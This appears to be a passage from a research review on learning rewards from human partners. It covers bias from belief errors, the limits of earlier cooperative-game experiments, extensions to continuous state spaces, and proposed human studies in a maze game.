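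*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a related result for learners that must estimate a hidden state. These learners infer rewards from people's comparisons rather than from responses to a commitment. With suitable tuning, the bias in the reward due to wrong beliefs about the state shrinks with the square root of the average belief error, so halving the bias requires cutting the average belief error to a quarter.

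### What the 2022 experiments left untried

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested their methods only with simulated partners who followed the learner's behavioural model, in environments with known transitions and at most 392 states. They leave large or continuous state spaces and real-world applications to future work.

In a continuous space, the learner cannot treat the reward of every state as a separate unknown, but it could assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to a wall. The inequalities would then be linear in the weights, and discounted feature totals would replace visits to states. In practice the learner would have to estimate those totals from simulated play, so the inequalities would need some slack even if the partner played perfectly.

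Kleine Buening and colleagues' later work on environment design provides part of what is missing. It covers continuous spaces and can compare environments by running policies in simulators, without an explicit transition function, but the expert in it acts alone.

In the cooperative game, the learner would need a further check if it had to learn the transition probabilities. If it estimates the cart's success rate as 0.8 from 100 attempted moves, the standard error is 0.04. It could infer the reward again with rates of 0.76 and 0.84 and see whether its best commitment changes. If so, watching more cart moves may be more useful than another query about the reward.

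Some later studies involve people, but in different games. Karabag and colleagues gave the cars in their driving simulator known payoffs, and AssistanceZero did not announce a policy to the people it helped.

Researchers could have people play Maze-Maker, showing each participant the rewards and the floor plan before every episode and recording the moves. Because the researchers would know the rewards, they could measure how often people choose the best move for the displayed plan, and whether people make fewer mistakes when a mistake would lose more reward. This would test the partner model before any learner relied on it to infer a reward.
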